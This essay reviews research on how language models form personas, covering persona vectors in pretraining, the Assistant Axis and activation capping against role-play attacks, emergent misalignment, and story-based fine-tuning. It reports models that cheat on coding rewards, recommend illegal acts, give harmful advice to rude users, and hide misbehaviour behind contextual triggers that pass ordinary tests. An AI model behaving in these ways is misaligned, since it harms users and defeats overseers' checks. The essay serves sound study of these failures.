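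Persona vectors form long before anyone trains a model to be an assistant. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for them in 17 intermediate versions of the Olmo 3 7B base model. Base models don't reliably follow instructions to adopt a persona, so the researchers described a character called Alex and had the model continue a story about him. They then used a judge model to select the coherent continuations that showed the target trait.

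The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. Earlier versions of the model couldn't write well enough for the method to work, so the traits may have been represented even sooner. The vectors developed at different rates. The vector for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour still barely worked at the end of pre-training.

Vectors from early in pre-training could still steer the finished Instruct model, even though their cosine similarity with the final base model's vectors was as low as 0.3. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training mostly adjusts the strength of existing personas. SFT weakened the effect of the impoliteness vector, probably because the example replies were polite. The effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors fell only at the DPO stage, and RLVR changed little.

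These results measure how readily a push brings out a trait, not how often the model shows it unprompted. They can therefore be consistent with Blank and colleagues' finding that sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3 emerges during DPO.

### The Assistant Axis

The ordinary assistant persona also has its own direction. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost. In each role, a model answered 240 questions under five prompts, for a total of 1,200 replies. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when it answers as itself, minus its average activation over all the roles it fully adopts.

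The axis closely matches the main way the roles differ. Reviewers, evaluators and consultants are near the Assistant end, and ghosts, bards and other fanciful characters are near the opposite end. The models became more likely to claim another identity when Lu and colleagues pushed them away from the Assistant end. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own name and maker, but after a push it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience.

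Part of this axis already exists before post-training. Lu and colleagues took the axis from tuned models and used it to steer the matching base models as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". When they steered toward the Assistant end, the completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious calling. The assistant persona seems to build on helpful human characters from the training text.

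Conversations can move a model along the axis without deliberate steering. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, coding and writing tasks kept the models close to the Assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI moved them away from it. The latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in a reply's position on the axis.

Models further from the Assistant end were also more likely to comply with a harmful request on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But distance alone doesn't determine behaviour. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon complied more often.

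To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis:

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

In this formula, v is the axis, h·v is the current position along it and τ is the minimum. If v has length 1, the minimum is 5 and the current position is 3, the software adds 2 units in the direction of the Assistant. If the position is above 5, it adds nothing. Applying this to several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful replies to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

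It's unclear whether drift away from the Assistant also explains the warm models' errors. Emotional messages cause drift, and sadness made three of the five models much less accurate. But "supportive" was among the traits closest to Llama's default persona, and pushing base models toward the Assistant end made them describe themselves as friendly and kind more often. The warm models may therefore have moved in some other direction.

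### A character inferred from examples

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) brings such findings together by proposing that a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This would explain why assistants sometimes describe themselves as human. In an example from Anthropic's short version of the post, Claude promised employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and a red tie.

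On this account, fine-tuning examples are evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. A model trained to sound like a supportive friend would pick up other habits of such friends, including a reluctance to contradict people.

The best-known support for this idea comes from *Emergent Misalignment*, in which Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws. The models then recommended illegal acts and expressed disturbing views in conversations unrelated to code. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class, the training had little effect on other conversations.

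Bayes' rule shows how an inferred character could produce both results. Suppose a model starts with a 1 in 1,000 probability that the Assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant adds an unrequested security flaw half of the time, and a helpful one does so 1% of the time. Each flawed example multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so the probability is about 5% after one example, 71% after two, and over 99% after three. If the user asks for flawed code for a class, both characters would provide it equally often, so the probability stays at 1 in 1,000.

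Real fine-tuning doesn't follow Bayes' rule this closely, and the numbers are invented. But there is some evidence of a malicious persona inside the affected models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026) compared models before and after such training using sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's activations into interpretable features. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest control over the bad behaviour. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

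Rewards can have a similar effect. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning also behaved worse outside those tasks. This wider misbehaviour fell when the training prompt presented the cheating as acceptable, a method known as inoculation prompting.

As with the goblins, the reward's effects spread beyond the rewarded behaviour. Here, changing the prompt also changed how far they spread, even though the reward criteria stayed the same.

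Inoculation can also be explained without characters, since a model trained with a prompt that asks for bad behaviour may simply learn to produce it when that prompt is present. Similarly, the goblin habit trained under a persona prompt appeared mostly under that prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. A model could then pass ordinary tests but misbehave when a conversation resembles its training. If a model misbehaves less without the prompt, that is therefore weak evidence that its overall character has stayed good.

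### Stories about other people

*Story Imprinting* (September 2026) tests how much of this depends on evidence about the Assistant. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.6 on short stories about humans, with no AI characters, and then tested the models in ordinary chats.

In one dataset of 6,000 stories, only 100 show a helpful character giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. After training on this dataset, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite users. With only harmless stories in the training data, the rate for rude users was 0.9%.

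In another, a character helps with spreadsheets while their body language suggests that they enjoy or dislike the work. The character never mentions this preference and always gives good advice. The researchers then asked Kimi K2.6 to choose between spreadsheet tasks and emotional support. It chose spreadsheets 43% of the time after neutral stories, 66% after stories about characters who liked them and 16% after stories about characters who didn't. The preference also carried over to a choice between logic puzzles and requests for comforting films or books.

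These results rule out the simplest alternative to the persona account, which is that a model just copies words that often appear together. No character in the stories says they dislike spreadsheets, so the model had no such statement to copy.

The researchers then asked which characters influence the Assistant most. They mixed stories about helpful and dismissive characters, giving each type its own odd habit. For example, when told not to do something, helpful characters start talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. In chats, the Assistant adopted the helpful character's habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive character's about 10%. Swapping the animals controlled for any difference between bees and crows. When a system prompt made the model dismissive, it favoured the dismissive character's habit instead.

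Even a university's name affected which characters' habits the Assistant adopted. The researchers wrote stories with a blank on a character's mug or sweatshirt, then filled in either an elite university or a less prestigious one. The Assistant adopted the character's habits 49.6% of the time when the university was elite and 21.7% when it wasn't. It isn't clear why. The Assistant may resemble people from elite universities because it is knowledgeable about technical subjects, or the model may give more weight to prestigious sources. The researchers doubt the second explanation because earlier work found that a source's credibility had little effect on what models learn from documents.

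*Story Imprinting* says its results complicate the persona selection model. A story about two humans is not direct evidence about the Assistant, and no character from pre-training is likely to have an urge to mention bees. The paper proposes that the model matches patterns in its internal states. When a chat puts the model in a state similar to one from the stories, it does what came next in the stories. The character's helpfulness and politeness matter a great deal, but whether the character is human or an AI seems to matter little.

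This explanation assumes less than the persona account. The model has to learn only associations between abstract features, such as being helpful and mentioning bees, rather than infer a complete character. The explanation also covers the cases that seem to need a persona, because features such as malice and harmful advice are associated in ordinary text. In the forum version of *The persona selection model*, Marks and colleagues write that they are unsure how complete their account is.

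The pattern-matching account has its own weakness, because nobody has defined the similarity between states independently of the results. If one character's habits transfer more than another's, the account implies that the first character's states were more similar, but nobody could have used it to predict the effect of a Yale sweatshirt. The experiments also used thousands of artificial stories with little else mixed in. In a base model, the preference for similar characters' habits was much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with text resembling ordinary pre-training data.

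The two accounts make nearly the same prediction for the warm models, because a supportive friend rarely contradicts people and supportive language rarely appears alongside a contradiction. Both also imply that examples of warm disagreement should weaken the link between warmth and agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using replies from skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but they did not test either approach.
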